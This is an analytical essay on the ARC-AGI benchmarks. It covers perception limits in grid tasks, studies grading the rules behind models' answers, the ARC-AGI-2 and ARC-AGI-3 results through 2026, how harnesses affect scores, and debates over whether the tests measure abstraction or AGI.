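In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar questioned whether o3's jump in score reflected an equally large improvement in reasoning. He sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 coped with up to perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle tasks of that size will solve many more of them, even if its reasoning is only slightly better.

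Two findings count against the idea that larger grids have harder rules. In LeGris and colleagues' data, people's success hardly depended on grid size. Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had solved. This left the rules essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged tasks.

The text format probably explains much of the difficulty. A model receives the grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart. It may then have to write up to 1,800 tokens without a mistake. In several of o3's failures, Bober-Irizar could see that the model had the right idea but had skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

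He had no access to o3 for the enlargement test, and the test can't distinguish misreading a grid from miscopying the answer. One could also argue that recognising a pattern at twice the size is part of abstraction. Still, his results make it doubtful that GPT-4o's 5% measured only its ability to abstract. They suggest that ARC understated the earlier models' reasoning ability and so exaggerated o3's improvement.

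Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with pictures in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o describe each picture in words, one at a time so that the descriptions could not give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a version with smaller grids, its success rate rose from 8% to 20%. It rose by 11 points on a second set of visual puzzles, and an older model gained 12.5 points on a third. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced most failures to misperceived pictures. This is good evidence about image input, but GPT-4o still failed four-fifths of the Mini-ARC tasks with the descriptions. The well-known ARC scores also come from models that read grids as text.

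### Grading the rules as well as the answers

In a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, published as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell argued that AI researchers should test models the way psychologists test babies and animals. One of her examples was Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight, because the horse had been reading people's faces.

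Mitchell proposed six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items, as she and Lewis did with their altered alphabets.
4. Find out how a system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance, which is the score on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.
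6. Study the errors and publish negative results.

Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) applied the fourth and fifth principles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that Mitchell, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard published in 2023. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids for each. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, and each concept appears in many forms, so a solver that only half understands a concept should get some of its puzzles wrong.

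The study compared the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with people from the 2023 study. People saw the grids as images. The models received them either as images or as numbers, with each digit standing for a colour, and in some runs could also write and run Python code. The scores below are for one attempt at each of the 480 test grids, with the models' reasoning effort set to medium.

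| Correct grids | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 did slightly better than people. But the researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and graded the rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "wrong" if it didn't fit them at all.

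In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each coded as an arbitrary digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. A typical human rule was to pick the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them from low to high and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but it relies on the numerical order of the digits, which has nothing to do with the puzzle. In an invented example, the rule works on a row coded 2, 3, 8. If the same colours appear in the order 3, 8, 2, the middle one is 8, but Claude's rule still gives 3.

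The next table covers only the correct grids, with text and Python for the models.

| Rule behind a correct grid | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's, so accuracy overstated o3's grasp of the concepts. If only correct answers with an intended rule count, o3's score falls from 75.6% to about 55%. The human score falls from 73% to between 54% and 68%, depending on how the rules that could not be graded are counted. This removes o3's small lead, though o3 may not have been far behind people.

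More reasoning did not make o3's correct answers more humanlike. Without Python, raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy on text tasks from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with an intended rule fell from 72% to 68%.

With images, by contrast, accuracy understated the models' ability to abstract, as Bober-Irizar had argued it did with text. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong numbers. Nearly half of o3's answers contained such a visual error. Python helped because it let o3 use image-processing software to read the grid.

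Some of the text results fit his argument too. o3 beat people 80% to 61% on counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row or column. On puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, which require copying most of a large grid, it scored 47% and people scored 89%.

### Can the stated rules be trusted?

A model might reach its answer in one way and then write down a different rule. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched its grid, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model (98% for o3 with text). A match is weak evidence when the answer is correct, because an intended and an unintended rule can produce the same grid. But just over half of o3's wrong text answers came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. If those grids followed the stated rules, as grids nearly always did, the unintended rule affected the answer and was not just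 a poor description written afterwards.

The rules vary from run to run. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the test grids three times, overall accuracy was stable, but the rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages are therefore a better guide to general tendencies than to how a model solves a particular puzzle. The grading also took judgement, although four graders working independently agreed with one another 85% of the time on average.

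Another objection is that people might also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours, though nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the assumption that a high score on these digits demonstrates humanlike abstraction, and that assumption is wrong however people would solve the tasks.

They also ran a preliminary test that doesn't depend on stated rules. They replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks with symbols such as ! and &, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The score of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, dropped from 77–81% to 63–67%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. Strings of symbols may also be harder for it to read, which would be a problem of perception. Either way, it still solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles without the digits.

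## What do the near-perfect scores of 2026 change?

ARC Prize launched a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, before OpenAI released o3 to the public. It keeps the coloured grids and the handful of demonstrations, but its rules are harder to work out. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a task may involve several steps of reasoning, rules that apply one after another, or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

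More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate the difficulty. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two to ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it. So every task is solvable by at least some people, though a task that most people fail could still qualify.

The first competition on ARC-AGI-2 ended in November 2025. NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won with 24%, using test-time training and a 4-billion-parameter language model. A month later, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% with software from the company Poetiq that has the model repeatedly check and revise its solutions. This raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Commercial models soon scored higher without such software. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026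 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

The competition entries also caught up, although they have to run offline and, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, on about $50 of computation for 120 tasks. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won with 91.25%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that three other teams also passed the 85% target.

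In January 2026, Chollet and his co-authors wrote that high accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, while high efficiency still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had achieved both, at about 42 cents a task. Either high efficiency was easier to reach than Chollet thought, or the teams found the new ideas quickly.

### Very small models

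One entry in the 2026 competition had 76 million parameters and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal. It learned from scratch rather than from a pretrained language model. GPT-3 is more than 2,000 times as large and scored 0% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

Chollet and colleagues describe an even smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It stores a draft answer and working notes as numbers, and runs both through the same small network up to 16 times to improve the draft. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time, starting from random numbers each time. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description is likely to capture the real rule. It then uses that description to fill in the missing grid. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's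 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

The program Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* searches for short rules with the help of hand-written detectors for things like objects and symmetry. It uses no neural network. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each.

These systems support Chollet's claim that ARC tests something other than how much text a model has absorbed. But their designers built them specifically for coloured grids, and by Chollet's formula much of their skill comes from priors that people supplied. They also score far below the large commercial models, which can do many other things. A system can solve a third of ARC-AGI-2 without scale, but that doesn't mean it could reach 95% without it.

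### Had the models practised?

ARC Prize warned in December 2025 that training on ARC-like puzzles was probably inflating the commercial scores. Its evidence was a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

This shows that Gemini had learned the format, but not that it had trained on the hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how practice on similar puzzles could still help. A developer can have a model generate and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden task may closely resemble one the model has already solved, leaving it little to work out. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose,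 or how many points it added. GPT-5.2 scored about 14 points lower when symbols replaced the usual digits, which suggests that familiarity helps somewhat.

By then Chollet had a new account of what language models lack. He and his co-authors accept that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to new problems. They say this ability is reliable only in fields where the model has enough knowledge and its answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. They argue that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. Their view of pretraining has not changed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without test-time reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, even on ARC-AGI-1.

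### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, was meant to be a test nobody could prepare for. It consists of small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win.

In an invented example, the grid shows a red square, a striped tile and a blue frame. Pressing a key moves the square. The square turns blue when it touches the striped tile, and the level ends when the blue square enters the frame. On the next level, a wall surrounds the frame, and the player discovers that clicking on the tile opens a gap in the wall. A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it.

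Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers ran automated players that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that random play could not beat any level after the first. They also checked that the games differed. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

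The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The average human tester scored only 48%, according to an estimate from the game logs in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

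Counting actions makes the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the grid puzzles were, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game. A model that tries everything will get a low score even if it wins. However, reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can do any amount of computation between moves.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model scored 0.51%. Two newer models did no better in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

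A model can do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and still do badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 83.9% and 72.4%. The gap between Inkling's scores may partly reflect practice on ARC-like grids, but the games also require exploration and memory, which the grids do not.

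### Does memory reveal the ability or supply it?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

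OpenAI had argued for these settings in July. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already work this way.

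The latest models show gaps of very different sizes:

| ARC-AGI-3 score | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the harness. It is probably an adapter score, since the listed scores for the other models are.)

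ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because it makes models easier to compare and their weaknesses easier to see. The choice of harness affects the rankings. Fable 5.2 leads clearly on the standard harness but comes third among the four with an adapter. One can also argue that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence, so a model that loses track of a game because its notes are poor has a real weakness.

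Still, the adapter contains no information about the games. It only gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which human players remember without trying. If the adapter supplied the ability, it should have worked for GPT-5.6 Sol too, but that model reached only 38.3% with much the same settings. On the standard harness, where neither model had the adapter, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9%, because it credits the model with the effect of the harness. But even 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though that estimate may be based on different games.

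The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning turned off. This complicates OpenAI's explanation, because there should be little private reasoning to preserve in that setting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a better record of the game itself.

Other harnesses provide more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. That figure is generous, because the researchers reran games with scores below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema also supplies a method that the model did not apply well enough by itself. But the model still had to discover the rules of every game, so its official score of 7.8% greatly understated its ability.

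The results of the open competition support the same conclusion. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's June entry, in which an open model with 27 billion parameters played by writing and running Python code. The team found that the model performed worse with hand-made tools and better when it could improvise.

### The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote

ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It did this without a harness like Schema prompting it to.

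Static puzzles hardly test for the compact causal models that Mitchell and Krakauer thought LLMs largely lacked. ARC-AGI-3 does more to test for them, because a player can learn what causes what only by intervening.

A written rule doesn't prove that the model relied on it, and the ConceptARC study found that reasoning models often reach correct answers through unintended rules. The games offer some protection against this because each new level changes the layout and adds new mechanics. A player that had learned only where things were on the previous level, like Mitchell's Breakout network, would waste moves or get stuck, which GPT-6 Astra seldom did. Its rules must have carried over from one level to the next, which is the kind of abstraction Mitchell's letter-string puzzles were designed to test.

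It is less clear how far the ability extends. The games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize says they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". They also meet one of Chollet's two conditions for reliable machine reasoning, since the game shows when a level is complete. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of invented games, much as developers may have done with grids. The hidden games would still be new to the model, but it would already have practiced learning unfamiliar games.

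### Are the goalposts moving?

The Next Web reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for that claim was lacking.

Chollet's defence of replacing a test each time a model passes it, which looks like moving the goalposts, rests on his criterion for AGI. He said with o3's result in December 2024 that AGI is reached when no tasks are left that are easy for people but hard for AI. On this view no single test was ever the goal. ARC Prize has been consistent about this. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same report in which it celebrated o3's score. When that test came out, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI would mean a gap of zero between what people find easy and what AI can do. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving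 target".

The criterion is weak in that it has no fixed end point. Someone may always think of another task, and if nobody does, the designers may just have run out of ideas. But it does provide a useful measure, which is how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3. Commercial models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after little more than five months.

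The tests have also become harder for ordinary people. An ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person half a minute, an ARC-AGI-2 task takes five minutes, and the average tester scores below 50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, may go further. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Most people would not find invention easy, so a model could fail these tasks and still meet Chollet's 2024 criterion, unless the tasks require only everyday inventiveness.

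It may also be hard to agree on what counts as invention. In its December announcement, ARC Prize mentioned the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude, and OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. ARC Prize took them as signs that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. By that description, proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, is closer to search than to invention. Chollet has long held that the two differ. In January, he and his co-authors still considered machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be firmly in the realm of science fiction. ARC-AGI-4 will need a definition of invention precise enough to test whether that is still true.
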